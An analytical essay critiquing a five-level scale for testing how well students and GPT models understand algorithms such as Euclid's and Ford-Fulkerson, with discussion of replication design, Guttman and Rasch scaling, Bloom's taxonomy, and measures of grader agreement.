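That may be right, although the grading of this question is a little unclear. GPT-4 averaged 0.63 at Level 4a without ever producing a correct network for it, so there must have been partial credit or easier variants of the question. A much smaller network is also arguably correct. It has two intermediate points, U and V. The start links to both and both link to the end, each link with capacity 3, and a link from U to V has capacity 1. If the algorithm always picks a path through the middle link, alternating between its two directions, each path carries one unit, so it takes six paths to reach the maximum flow of 6. With better paths it takes two. This is a standard way to show that Ford-Fulkerson can be slow, and a student who gave it would arguably understand more than one who drew six parallel routes. Reid and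 Vempala allow that more complex networks could be correct too, but a grader would have to recognize one.

The Level 5a question was harder. It asked for an example of why the algorithm has to track capacity in the reverse direction, even if it always takes the shortest available path. Here is one that works, with every link having capacity 1:

- a short route: start → A → B → end
- a detour into B: start → C → D → B
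- a detour out of A: A → E → F → end

The algorithm takes the short route first. This fills the only link into A and the only link from B to the end, so without reverse capacity it stops with a flow of 1. With reverse capacity, it can send flow from the start through C and D to B, back along the link to A, and on through E and F to the end, which raises the total to 2, the maximum. Constructing this example requires thinking of a first step that looks good but turns out to be a mistake. The undergraduates scored 0.00 on this task and GPT-4 scored 0.13, while the doctoral students averaged 1.40.

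The models did far better on the Level 4a question for Euclid's algorithm, which asks for the number below 55 that takes the most steps. GPT-4 averaged 1.9 and GPT-4o 2.0. Four of the ten students given this question answered correctly, some because they noticed that 55 is a Fibonacci number. GPT-3.5 averaged only 0.5, though five of its twelve answers gave the right number, 34. The explanation in one of those five was that 34 is the largest number below 55 that shares a common factor with it, but the factor given was 1, which every number shares with 55. Reid and Vempala conclude that a correct answer is not direct evidence of understanding, and they gave 0.67 for a right number with a nonsensical explanation.

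#### Hedges and false counterexamples

Some of the errors appeared in answers that were otherwise right. GPT-4 got full marks 92% of the time for explaining why consecutive Fibonacci numbers are the worst case for Euclid's algorithm. In one of these explanations, it wrote that each Fibonacci number is "relatively close to" the sum of the two before it, when it is exactly that sum. In several other answers, models wrote that Ford-Fulkerson "potentially" tracks reverse capacity, when any correct implementation must do so. Reid and Vempala suggest that such hedging might be useful in a subject like health, where overconfidence does harm, but in mathematics it turns true statements into false ones.

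One of their examples is less clear. GPT-4 called the golden ratio "one of the most irrational numbers", which they list as a mistake. Mathematicians do talk this way. The golden ratio is, in a precise sense, the hardest number to approximate with fractions, and the reason is closely related to the question GPT-4 was answering: when one runs Euclid's algorithm on consecutive Fibonacci numbers, the larger number contains the smaller only once at every division except the last. One grader might therefore see a slip where another sees a sign of real insight. (Whether GPT-4 had any such insight is another matter, since the phrase is common in popular mathematics.)

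The false counterexamples are harder to excuse. One question asked whether the greatest common divisor of three numbers a, b and c equals GCD(GCD(a, b), GCD(b, c)). It does, because a number divides all three exactly when it divides both of the inner results. GPT-3.5 called the statement false and offered 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample. It correctly calculated that both sides are 2, then wrote that they were not equal. GPT-4 and GPT-4o noticed when their counterexamples failed but kept trying others, and after many failures some of their answers became gibberish. No student did anything like this. The instruction to be concise may have made the problem worse, because a model that gives its verdict before doing any work has to continue from that verdict even when it is wrong.

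Ten of 25 model explanations of Euclid's algorithm compared it to measuring two ropes or sticks with the longest piece that fits both exactly. None of the six students used a physical analogy. The rope-and-stick analogy is good, but three of the ten explanations that used it made no physical sense. One, generated by GPT-3.5, included a step of wrapping the shorter rope around the length of the longer one. The explanations were intended for students who struggle with division, who would be the least able to spot such a mistake.

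### Limits of the evidence

The 23 students were spread over six surveys, so each survey had about four students, or about two when undergraduates and doctoral students are counted separately. Nine students saw the six-flow question, ten saw the question about 55, five explained Ford-Fulkerson, and six explained Euclid's algorithm. No survey contained more than one of these, so the counts add up to 30 students, which is hard to reconcile with 23. The counts presumably include some of the people whom Reid and Vempala left out of the averages.

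They left out 11 of the 34 students, who either reported not understanding the algorithm or finished less than half of the survey. All 11 were undergraduates, nearly half of that group. Leaving them out probably raised the undergraduate averages and narrowed the apparent gap with the doctoral students, so it doesn't favor the prediction about education. But it also removed the students who should have scored lowest, and a test of understanding should give low scores to people who say they have none. Some students who didn't understand Ford-Fulkerson took the Euclid survey instead, so the assignment to algorithms wasn't entirely random.

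The surveys also always began with Level 1 and ended with Level 5. Tired students do worse on later questions, so scores could decline from question 1 to question 5 even if the levels were equally difficult. Reid and Vempala mention fatigue as a problem for comparing students with GPT, but it is just as much of a problem for their evidence about the order of the levels.

Each survey also had only one question per level, so a hard level can't be distinguished from a hard question. At Level 4a, GPT-4 averaged 1.9 on Euclid's algorithm and 0.63 on Ford-Fulkerson, a bigger difference than most of those between neighboring levels. The Level 3 questions also differ a lot. For Euclid's algorithm, respondents write the whole function, while in one Ford-Fulkerson survey they only fill in a missing condition in a search routine, checking that a link has spare capacity and leads somewhere new. A good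 programmer could do that without knowing what Ford-Fulkerson is for, and a doctoral student who rarely uses Python might fail. This could be why the doctoral students did worse at Level 3 than at Level 4a, in which case the reversal has little to do with understanding.

The models' results are less certain than they look. GPT-4 took about sixty surveys, so its error bars are fairly narrow, but it is only one test-taker. The error bars measure how much its answers vary when the same questions are repeated, not how well it would do on questions outside the small set that the surveys draw on. If GPT-4 had memorized that 34 goes with 55, it would get that question right every time, and the error bar would shrink to zero.

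The students and models also took slightly different tests. The students saw the networks as pictures, while GPT received them as text. A picture often makes a blocked route obvious, whereas a reader has to piece the network together from a list of links and capacities, so the format may partly explain the undergraduates' lead over GPT-4o at Level 2 (2.00 against 1.30). Students could also leave a question blank, as three did with the six-flow network, while the models nearly always wrote something.

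The prompt also affects accuracy. In a separate experiment with 200 random flow problems, Reid and Vempala compared the models' accuracy with and without a worked example in the chat. The example raised GPT-3.5's accuracy, barely changed GPT-4o's and slightly lowered GPT-4's. A level on the scale therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and a different prompt could change the ranking of two models that are close.

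Reid and Vempala also don't report how many people graded the answers, how often graders agreed, or whether they knew which answers came from GPT. These details hardly matter for a calculation, but they could matter a great deal at Levels 4b and 5b, where the models did best. GPT writes fluently and at length, while a volunteer on the fourth question of a survey may write two lines. The doctoral students averaged 0.67 for explaining Ford-Fulkerson, equivalent to meeting one of the three criteria. Doctoral students who could construct the hard counterexample probably understood the algorithm better than that. More likely, they didn't bother to write a good explanation, or the graders preferred GPT's style.

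Reid and Vempala caution that their results don't imply that GPT-4 understands the algorithms better than undergraduates do, because the groups were small and other factors such as fatigue could explain the difference. The same caution should apply to their statement that GPT-4 performs at the level of doctoral students, which is based on even fewer people.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have applied the five-level scale to a later model. Reid's own list of publications, as of late 2025, contains no follow-up. This is a pity, because giving later models the questions that GPT-4 failed would be an obvious next step and would take an afternoon.

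The nearest substitute is *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of problem solving. It gave 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, more than 3,000 new problems, each requiring just one of 27 algorithms, and told the models which one to use. The best model got 63% of the network flow problems right, and the strongest models got around 90% on simple procedures such as recursion. *AlgBench* also found that models often set up a correct algorithm and then abandoned it halfway for another approach. Similarly, the GPT models of 2024 could write the code for an algorithm and still make mistakes when running it by hand. But the benchmark has no questions about explaining an algorithm to someone, so its results can't be translated into levels on the scale.

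In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, one of the models in the trial, and o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, on two take-home algorithms exams at ETH Zurich. They mixed the models' answers with those of more than 120 students on each exam, without the graders' knowledge. GPT-4o failed, while o1-preview passed and beat the median student on some exercises. The exams were much harder than Reid and Vempala's survey, and students had two weeks to design new algorithms and prove that they work. The two results are therefore compatible, but a survey result described as "comparable with doctoral students" did not mean that GPT-4o could pass a third-year undergraduate course.

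### An adequate replication

The trial shows that one can write questions for each level, that students and models can both answer them, and that the scores separate doctoral students from undergraduates and GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. It also shows that mathematical and language questions can give very different results for the same test-taker. It does not settle whether the levels are in the right order.

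Settling that would take a larger replication. Eight algorithms would be a reasonable start, including some for sorting, searching and finding shortest paths, with at least five questions for each branch of each level. Each student could take two algorithms and answer two questions on each at Levels 1, 2, 3, 4a, 4b, 5a and 5b. At five minutes per question, the 28 questions would take about two hours and twenty minutes, preferably split over two sittings. The questions should come in random order so that fatigue affects all levels equally. Students who say they don't understand the algorithm should stay in the study.

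Two hundred students would be enough to estimate roughly how often students pass a higher level while failing a lower one. If 10% of them did, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. With 23 students it is about 12 points, which is too wide to tell whether such exceptions are rare or common.

Testing twenty different models a few times each would be better than testing three models thirty times. Half of the students and half of the model runs could get the networks as pictures and the rest as text, to show how much the format matters. The researchers should also settle the instructions in advance and publish them.

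Computations and code can be checked automatically, but two people should grade every explanation independently, without knowing who wrote it. Having two grades for each explanation would also make it easy to report how closely the graders agree. With 200 students, there would be 1,600 explanations and 3,200 gradings, which would take just over 100 hours at two minutes each. Universities already do this kind of double grading on a similar scale. In one of the exams in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), ten pairs of graders marked the code of 570 students. Each pair was given about 57 students, and both graders marked all of them independently.

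Blinding takes some care, because model answers are easy to recognize. Ding and colleagues removed headings, bullet points and restatements of the problem from them before grading. This is fine for a proof, but the layout of an explanation may help make it clear. It would be simpler to ask everyone for plain paragraphs under the same word limit. Ding and colleagues also had each model answer three times and submitted the best attempt, an advantage the students didn't have. A replication should grade either the first answer or all three.

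A gap between doctoral students and undergraduates is weak evidence that the scale measures understanding, because the two groups differ in many other ways, including practice at writing and taking tests. The replication should therefore also include a practical task outside the scale, such as finding bugs, for algorithms as different as sorting and network flow.

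## Whether levels of understanding form an order in people

A study of two hundred students would show who passed and failed at each level, and researchers would have to decide whether those results show that the levels form an order. Education researchers have faced the same question with other sets of levels, including one for how students think about algorithms. They have found some signs that people move up such levels as they learn, but little evidence that a person has to pass one level before reaching the next.

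### Counting the misfits

On a perfect Guttman scale, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, anyone who passes a level also passes every level below it. High-jump heights come close, since someone who clears 1.50 meters can nearly always clear 1.30. Tests of French, algebra and swimming don't form such a scale, because a person can be good at any one of these without being good at the others.

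The coefficient of reproducibility measures how close real answers come to a perfect scale:

reproducibility = 1 − errors / responses

A student's number of errors is the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the student's pattern to fit. A student who passes Levels 1, 2 and 4 has one error, because changing either the fail at Level 3 or the pass at Level 4 would make the pattern fit. A student who passes only Levels 4 and 5 has two errors.

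Suppose 23 students, the number in Reid and Vempala's averages, each answer one question at five levels, giving 115 responses. With 12 errors, the coefficient is 1 − 12/115 = 0.896, just under the customary minimum of 0.90. With 11 errors it would be 0.904, so a single answer can change whether the scale passes. The method of counting errors matters even more. Some researchers compare each student's pattern with the one expected from the student's total, which gives the student who passes Levels 1, 2 and 4 two errors instead of one. If 12 students had one such misfit each, the coefficient would be 0.79 by this method instead of 0.896.

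The coefficient also makes weak scales look good. If students answered all five questions by tossing a coin, it would average 0.775. Easy questions raise it further, because a question that everyone passes adds responses without adding errors. If all 23 students pass Level 1, leaving that question out lowers the coefficient from 0.896 to 0.870. Everyone would probably pass Level 1 of the five-level scale, since every group got full marks on GCD(24, 15) in the 2024 trial.

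Very hard questions have the same effect. If 100%, 95%, 90%, 50% and 10% of students passed the five levels, and passing one level were unrelated to passing another, the coefficient would still average about 0.97. A researcher therefore has to compare the coefficient with the value that the pass rates alone would produce.

### Allowing for slips

A perfect scale has no room for slips. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that does. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both in the same units, and the probability of a right answer is

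P(right) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

The Rasch model is the simplest in item response theory, a family of methods that estimate people's abilities and the difficulties of questions together from the answers. In this model, a person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

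A student whose ability is two units above a Level 3 question and one unit above a Level 4 question will fail the easier one and pass the harder one about 9% of the time (0.12 × 0.73). Some out-of-order answers are therefore normal even when the levels are correctly placed, and the model gives an estimate of how many to expect.

For the five-level scale to work, its questions should fall into bands of difficulty, with nearly every Level 3 question harder than nearly every Level 2 question. Checking this takes several questions per level and many people. When n people answer a question, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√n, and it is that low only if each person has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. The margin of error is therefore at least 0.8 units with 23 people and about 2 units with four, roughly the number of students who took each survey in the 2024 trial.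 Telling apart two questions that differ by half a unit takes at least 125 people, and more if many of them find the questions far too easy or too hard, so 200 seems like a sensible minimum.

The model also assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If theorists find proofs easier than code and programmers find the reverse, no single set of difficulties will fit both groups. Even a good fit would show only that the higher levels are harder, not that people must reach the lower levels first. For example, fewer people can juggle than can ride a bicycle, but learning to juggle doesn't require learning to ride.

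### Four ways to think about an algorithm

*Exploring students' understanding of the concept of algorithm* (Perrenet, Groote and Kaasenbrood, 2005) describes the scale most similar to the five-level one. It has four levels of abstraction: execution, program, object (which later researchers call the algorithm level) and problem. Suppose a teacher asks how long Euclid's algorithm takes. A student at the execution level might time a run on her laptop. At the program level, she would say the time depends on the numbers. At the object level, she would say the number of divisions grows at most in proportion to the number of digits, whatever the programming language. At the problem level, she might ask how fast any method for finding a greatest common divisor could be.

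Their questionnaire asked students to define "algorithm" and then to respond to six statements, such as "An algorithm is a program, written in a programming language." Students could agree, disagree or do both, but they had to give a reason, and the researchers scored mainly the reasons. About 200 bachelor's students from three year groups took part, and the researchers collected questionnaires several times during one year. Each student's level was the median level of their answers.

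Most answers were at the program or object level. The level generally rose during the year and from one year group to the next, mainly from the second level to the third. However, students' levels had little relation to their results on subject tests. This casts some doubt on whether the questionnaire measures how well students understand algorithms, though the tests may have rewarded other skills.

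Perrenet and colleagues considered the scoring reliable because several raters' scores correlated well enough. They were less sure it was valid, since a student could copy a standard definition into a short answer without understanding it. Two of them, Perrenet and Kaasenbrood, therefore interviewed nine students for *Levels of abstraction in students' understanding of the concept of algorithm* (2006). The students filled in the questionnaire while thinking aloud and then answered questions about the 34 technical terms they had used. The students understood the term at least reasonably well in about 75% of cases and clearly didn't in about 5%. In the other 20%, the interviewers couldn't tell in the time they had.

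Perrenet and Kaasenbrood concluded that the questionnaire was valid. The interviews make it unlikely that most students were parroting definitions, although nine students is a small sample, and knowing what "greedy" means is different from thinking about algorithms as objects. But neither study tested whether the levels come in order. The researchers assumed that a student who reaches a level keeps the lower ones, and they never gave object-level students an execution task that they might fail. The rise from year to year fits a sequence of levels, but it would also appear if later courses only taught students to talk about algorithms in more abstract terms.

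### The same levels with tasks

A more recent study did set tasks at all four levels. Zhang, Aivaloglou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Algorithmic Abstraction Skills in Higher Education*, gave 30 students in the Netherlands about an hour of questions on sorting. Twelve studied computer science and eighteen studied other subjects. These are their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Level | Typical task | Computer science | Other subjects |
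|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Define sorting and say where it is useful | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Algorithm | Plan a procedure step by step and consider its efficiency | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Program | Put jumbled code in order and write a Python version | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Execution | Find bugs and describe how to check the code | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Both groups did best at the highest level of abstraction and worst at the lowest. We would expect the opposite if the levels formed a scale with execution at the bottom.

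The tasks probably explain much of this. Almost anyone can say something sensible about sorting, while debugging takes practice. Seven participants didn't write the Python version, and students' reasons included lack of time, weak Python and the fact that languages already have sorting functions. The averages for different levels also may not be comparable, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled each level so that the minimum became 0 and the maximum became 1. This is a problem if they used the lowest and highest scores that students actually got, instead of the lowest and highest possible.

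The scales used in Reid and Vempala's trial and in the Delft study both have a bottom level called execution. In the trial it meant finding GCD(24, 15), which everyone could do, and in the Delft study it meant debugging, which hardly anyone did well. A level's difficulty seems to depend at least as much on the question written for it as on the level itself.

The Delft study also casts some doubt on Reid and Vempala's decision to leave out students who said they didn't understand the algorithm. In Delft, the level students thought they had mastered correlated only weakly with their total score (0.22, not statistically significant), while their programming proficiency and previous training correlated with it at 0.42 and 0.40. With 30 people, the true correlation for self-assessment could be anything from slightly negative to fairly strong, so this result is only a reason for caution.

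### Bloom's taxonomy

Bloom's taxonomy, to which Reid and Vempala link their levels through Mayer, has had much more testing. The original version had six categories: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Bloom and his coauthors thought they formed a cumulative hierarchy. *Rethinking Bloom's Taxonomy* (Anderson, 1999) explains that in such a hierarchy each category is necessary but not sufficient for the ones above it.

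If each level affects only the next one, the correlations between scores should shrink as the levels get further apart. Suppose neighboring levels correlate at 0.64. Levels two steps apart should then correlate at about 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, and levels three steps apart at about 0.26. Suppose instead that no level affects another, but that general ability correlates with each of them at 0.8. Every pair will then correlate at 0.64, however far apart the levels are. The two cases therefore differ only in the correlations between levels that aren't neighbors.

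In *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973) used regression to test whether the taxonomy's levels form a hierarchy. If they do, neighboring levels should be linked, but distant levels should not. When the researchers added general ability to the model, they found that both kinds of link depended heavily on it. If a student who did well on comprehension also did well on application, this could largely be because able students tend to do well on both.

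*Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (2022) summarizes more specific faults that other researchers found. Kropp and colleagues reported in 1966 that synthesis and evaluation were in the wrong order. In 1981, Hill and McGaw found direct links between categories that aren't neighbors, such as comprehension and analysis, and evidence that knowledge belongs to a different structure. The 2001 revision made knowledge a separate dimension, swapped the top two categories and relaxed the hierarchy, so that a student may be able to do something complex without having mastered everything simpler.

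In a small study, *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling to Investigate Learning Taxonomy Assumptions*, Pattisapu Fox and Golden (2020) analyzed two psychology exams, taken by 86 and 47 students. They sorted the questions into three groups by skill: explaining, classifying or comparing, and inferring or interpreting. They then compared two models. In one, each group of questions needed only its own skill. In the other, all questions also needed a shared skill, such as remembering. The model without the shared skill fit both exams better.

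This is hard to reconcile with Madaus and colleagues' result, in which a common factor dominated. One possible reason is that Pattisapu Fox and Golden sorted the questions by key words. *Probing Internal Assumptions* classified 940 biology questions by reading them and found no clear relation between the words in a prompt and the thinking it required. If key words are a poor guide, the three groups may have been too mixed for the comparison to mean much. The finding is also a warning for anyone writing questions for the five-level scale, because the word "explain" doesn't put a question at Level 4b.

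Anderson, who helped lead the revision, kept the idea that the categories become more complex but reserved judgment on whether they are cumulative. He thought this depended on the subject and on what the student had already learned. For example, if a lecturer has told her class that Euclid's algorithm takes more steps for 55 and 34 than for 55 and any other smaller number, a Level 4a question about this tests only memory. Anderson also expected the taxonomy's structure to be more visible in scoring rubrics than in tasks. When students are asked why the algorithm works, one might give an example, another might recite a rule and a third might prove it. Perrenet and colleagues similarly assigned levels to students' reasons, whereas the five-level scale assigns them to the questions.

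### Levels in geometry

In the 1950s, the Dutch educators Dina van Hiele-Geldof and Pierre van Hiele proposed levels of understanding in geometry. Roughly, a child first recognizes a square by how it looks, then learns its properties, then sees that every square is a rectangle, then proves theorems, and finally compares whole systems of axioms. Zalman Usiskin's study at the University of Chicago examined whether researchers could assign each student to one of these levels. According to *Van Hiele Levels and Achievement in Secondary School Geometry*, a page by the university's school mathematics project, the study tested about 2,500 students in five states at the start and end of a one-year geometry course. The test had 25 multiple-choice questions, five for each level. To relate the levels to achievement, the researchers also tested what students knew at the start and how well they could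 write proofs.

With five questions per level, a student can miss one and still pass the level, but someone has to choose the pass mark. If each question has five options, a student who guesses will get at least three out of five right about 6% of the time and at least four less than 1% of the time. A pass mark of four therefore guards better against guessing, but it also fails more students who usually answer correctly. A student with an 80% chance on every question at the first three levels passes all three 84% of the time if the mark is three, and only 40% of the time if it is four. The stricter mark would often make her look as if she had skipped a level or never reached the third. In the five-level scale's first trial, which had one question per level, she would get all three right 51% of the time.

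The van Hiele test has only 25 questions and covers one school subject, yet researchers are still working on it after about forty years of use. In 2022, its creators and three colleagues documented its use and suggested revisions. In 2023, Denisse Thompson and a team of measurement specialists analyzed answers from a later field study with newer statistical models.

Computing educators face similar work when they build concept inventories, short tests of the ideas students most often get wrong. The Basic Data Structures Inventory, for example, covers topics such as linked lists and trees. Educators usually ask teachers which ideas matter, interview students to find common mistakes, turn those mistakes into wrong answer choices, and try out the questions on large classes.

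The answer options for GCD(462, 946), for example, might be 22, 2, 11, 21 and 0. The correct answer is 22. A student who picks 2 may think the GCD is the smallest common prime factor, and one who picks 11 may think it is the largest. Someone who runs Euclid's algorithm correctly but reports the last quotient gets 21, and someone who reports the last remainder gets 0. Each wrong answer is informative only if interviews confirm that students pick it for the expected reason. The five-level scale would need answer options designed and checked this way for every algorithm it covers.

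### What to expect from the five-level scale

If the question writers make the higher levels harder, average scores in a larger trial will probably fall from Level 1 to Level 5. Many students will probably still pass a level after failing a lower one. This is likely at Level 3, as the doctoral students' averages in the first trial suggested, and at Level 4b, because writing for a beginner is a separate skill.

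A strict order is more plausible within the mathematical branch. Someone who can't work through the divisions for 55 and 34 will have trouble checking whether doubling a number adds a division. Levels 1, 2, 4a and 5a might therefore form an order even if Levels 3, 4b and 5b don't fit into it. Researchers could test those four levels separately from the other three, using several questions per level and a measure of general ability, such as grades in an unrelated course.

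A teaching experiment would be even better evidence. Researchers could find students who can neither trace the algorithm (Level 2) nor construct examples (Level 4a), and teach them only to construct examples. If Level 2 is a prerequisite, hardly any of them should learn to do this while still being unable to trace the algorithm. If a fifth of them did, Level 2 would not be a prerequisite, even if average scores fell steadily from one level to the next.

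#### Using the levels as a profile

A scale can be useful without a strict order. Teachers kept using Bloom's categories after researchers found evidence against the hierarchy, because the categories help them see what their exams cover. In the biology sample, questions about remembering and understanding were so common that the researchers added 106 questions from standardized exams to get more of the other kinds. The five levels could similarly show what tests of algorithms cover, and could give each test-taker a profile, such as "passes Levels 1, 2 and 4b".

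A profile takes more testing, though. With five questions for each of the scale's seven parts, counting both branches, and five minutes per question, a student would need almost three hours per algorithm.

Profiles also don't always produce a ranking. A school can decide for itself which skills matter most, but a public leaderboard would need one set of weights for everybody, and different weights could reverse the order of two models.

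## How far graders agree, human and machine

A profile such as "passes Levels 1, 2 and 4b" depends on someone deciding that an explanation passes. A program can grade most answers at Levels 1 to 3. At Level 1, it checks that the answer to GCD(24, 15) is 3. At Level 2, it checks that each line of the calculation is a true equation, that the remainder is smaller than the divisor, and that the next line uses the right two numbers. At Level 3, it runs the test-taker's function on a few hundred pairs. Level 3 also allows a description in ordinary language, which needs a reader. Programs can do part of the grading at Levels 4a and 5a, such as counting the divisions for 55 and 34 or testing a proposed counterexample.

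Grading levels 4b and 5b requires judgment. Suppose a student tells a beginner only that the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 is the side of the largest square tile that covers a 24-by-15 floor without cutting. This is true and easy to picture, but it doesn't say how to find the tile, so graders could disagree about whether it explains the algorithm. Reid and Vempala acknowledge that the quality of an explanation can be subjective. They reported no agreement figures for their trial, so the best evidence comes from people who graded similar answers.

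### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. It is easy to understand, but two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each score. Suppose two graders judge 50 explanations as pass or fail and agree on 44 of them. Here are two ways that could happen:

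| | Most answers pass | Half the answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 42 | 22 |
| Both graders fail | 2 | 22 |
| Only grader A passes | 3 | 3 |
| Only grader B passes | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

If two graders each pass 45 of the 50 answers, or 90%, they would both pass an answer 81% of the time by chance and both fail it 1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 88% of the answers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. When each grader passes half the answers, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 88% agreement gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

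The low value is informative, even though both cases have 44 agreements, because it shows that the graders rarely agree on which answers fail. When most answers pass, at least one grader fails eight answers, and both fail only two of them. Anyone who wanted to know which explanations are bad would learn little from these graders. When half the answers pass, at least one grader fails 28 answers, and both fail 22 of them.

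For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each classified political texts, working independently from the same written instructions. Pairs of them agreed 88% of the time on whether a text concerned fiscal policy, with a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.73. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues, but the coefficient was only 0.37 because few texts did, which made agreement by chance more likely.

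This matters for language models because nearly all of their explanations may pass, as GPT-4's explanations of the Fibonacci question did in 2024. When almost all the explanations are good, percentage agreement will be high even if the graders can't recognize a bad one, and kappa may be low even if they grade carefully. If both graders pass all 50 answers, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

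Some researchers switch to a coefficient less sensitive to lopsided scores. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) mention one, Gwet's AC1, in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* For the example above, AC1 would be 0.85 when most answers pass and 0.76 when half do, which reverses the order. AC1 seems fine as an extra figure, but on its own it would hide the graders' trouble with failing answers. A better remedy is to measure agreement on a mix of strong and weak answers, including some from students and older models, and to publish the full table of counts.

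### Coefficients for a score from 0 to 2

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 0 against a 2 counts no more than a 1 against a 2. This suits a pass-or-fail decision but loses information on a 0-to-2 score. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

Suppose two graders score 60 answers, each giving twenty 0s, twenty 1s and twenty 2s, and they disagree on 12. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 regardless of how large the disagreements are. Quadratically weighted kappa is 0.85 if all 12 disagreements are by one point, and 0.40 if one grader gives a 0 and the other a 2 in all 12. Weighted kappa is a good choice for a single pair of graders who both score everything on the 0-to-2 scale.

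Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders and copes with missing scores, which makes it more practical for a large study in which nobody grades everything. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The researcher also chooses how to measure the size of a disagreement. For the explanation scores, the squared difference is reasonable because each of the three criteria (correctness, audience and intuition) is worth two thirds of a point. For two graders and a pass or fail decision, alpha is almost the same as kappa. In the example with 50 answers, the alpha values are 0.34 and 0.76.

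Any agreement coefficient calculated on the total score can miss disagreement on individual criteria. If one grader gives the tile explanation marks for correctness and intuition, and another gives it marks for audience and intuition, both totals are 1.33, even though the graders disagree on whether the explanation is correct. So agreement should be calculated for each criterion as well.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. Suppose differences between answers contribute a variance of 0.30, differences in the graders' strictness contribute 0.05, and everything else contributes 0.15. The ICC for a single grader is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Averaging two graders halves the last two variances, which raises the ICC to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The ICC is most useful for deciding how many graders to hire. It treats scores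 as continuous, so it is a rough fit for a single score of 0, 1 or 2 and suits an average over several questions better.

Some researchers report an ordinary correlation between two graders, but this doesn't measure whether one is stricter than the other. If one grader always gives two thirds of a point less, the correlation is still 1, yet many answers could pass with one grader and fail with the other. The absolute-agreement version of the ICC counts this difference as disagreement.

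Organizational psychologists often use r_WG, which measures how closely a group of raters agrees about one thing:

r_WG = 1 − variance of the scores / variance expected if raters chose at random

For three equally likely scores (0, 1 and 2), the random variance is 2/3. If four graders give an explanation 2, 2, 2 and 1, the variance of their scores is 0.25 and r_WG is 0.63. r_WG can identify the explanations that graders disagree on. It is much less useful as evidence that a rubric works, because graders who give every answer a 2 get a perfect r_WG without distinguishing between answers. In the example with 50 answers, the average r_WG is 0.76 in both columns.

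### How high is high enough

The usual thresholds for alpha are 0.80 for good agreement and 0.667 for the lowest acceptable. Coleman (2017) lists these and several others in *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies*, a review for the exam organization Cambridge Assessment. A kappa of 0.76 is "substantial" under one set of labels and "excellent" under another. The usual minimum for percentage agreement is 70%, which the two graders who pass 90% of answers at random would easily exceed.

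An alpha of 0.80 means that graders disagree a fifth as often as they would by chance. They can reach it while disagreeing on 10% of answers if half of all answers pass, but on only 3.6% if 90% pass. The quality of the grades doesn't change abruptly at either rate of disagreement.

Agreement between experts on the same task can also serve as the standard. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* because they considered the verbal labels for kappa arbitrary. Three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person had a problem and another offered support. Across 21 rating questions, the median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. The experts agreed well on behavior visible in the text, such as giving practical advice (0.77), but less on whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding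 by paraphrasing (0.43). Graders of algorithm explanations will probably have the same difficulty, because it is easier to agree on whether an explanation contains an analogy than on whether it conveys intuition.

Expert agreement is a sensible standard for judging a new grader, but it can't show whether the scores are good enough to use, because that depends on the decision. If a company compares two models on 800 explanations each, much of the random disagreement averages out. But a student whom a school places at Level 4b after one explanation has no other scores to offset a stricter grader's.

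### Graders of code explanations

Computing educators have a type of question close to Level 4b, in which the student reads a short piece of code and says in plain English what it does. Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020) developed a seven-point rubric for such answers in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*. In one example, the code subtracts a number y from every element of a list x. An answer that says so clearly gets 6, the top score. A student who thinks the code sets every element to −y gets 2 for seeing that the same operation applies to each element but getting the operation wrong. An answer gets 4 if its wording is ambiguous but the student probably understood the code.

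Trained graders used the rubric on 10,024 answers to 52 questions. The median alpha between the first two graders of each question was 0.775. Alpha was above 0.80 for 22 questions, between 0.667 and 0.80 for 15, and below the usual minimum of 0.667 for the other 15 (29%).

Two of the low alpha values have different causes. One question showed code that prints the numbers in a list, each on its own line. One grader gave a 3 to answers that didn't mention the separate lines, and the other gave similar answers a 6, so alpha was negative. The graders hadn't discussed the question beforehand, and one sentence in the rubric would have prevented the disagreement. On the other question, the graders disagreed about as much as usual, but 97% of the answers scored 4, 5 or 6. With so little variation, the disagreement expected by chance was small, which lowered alpha.

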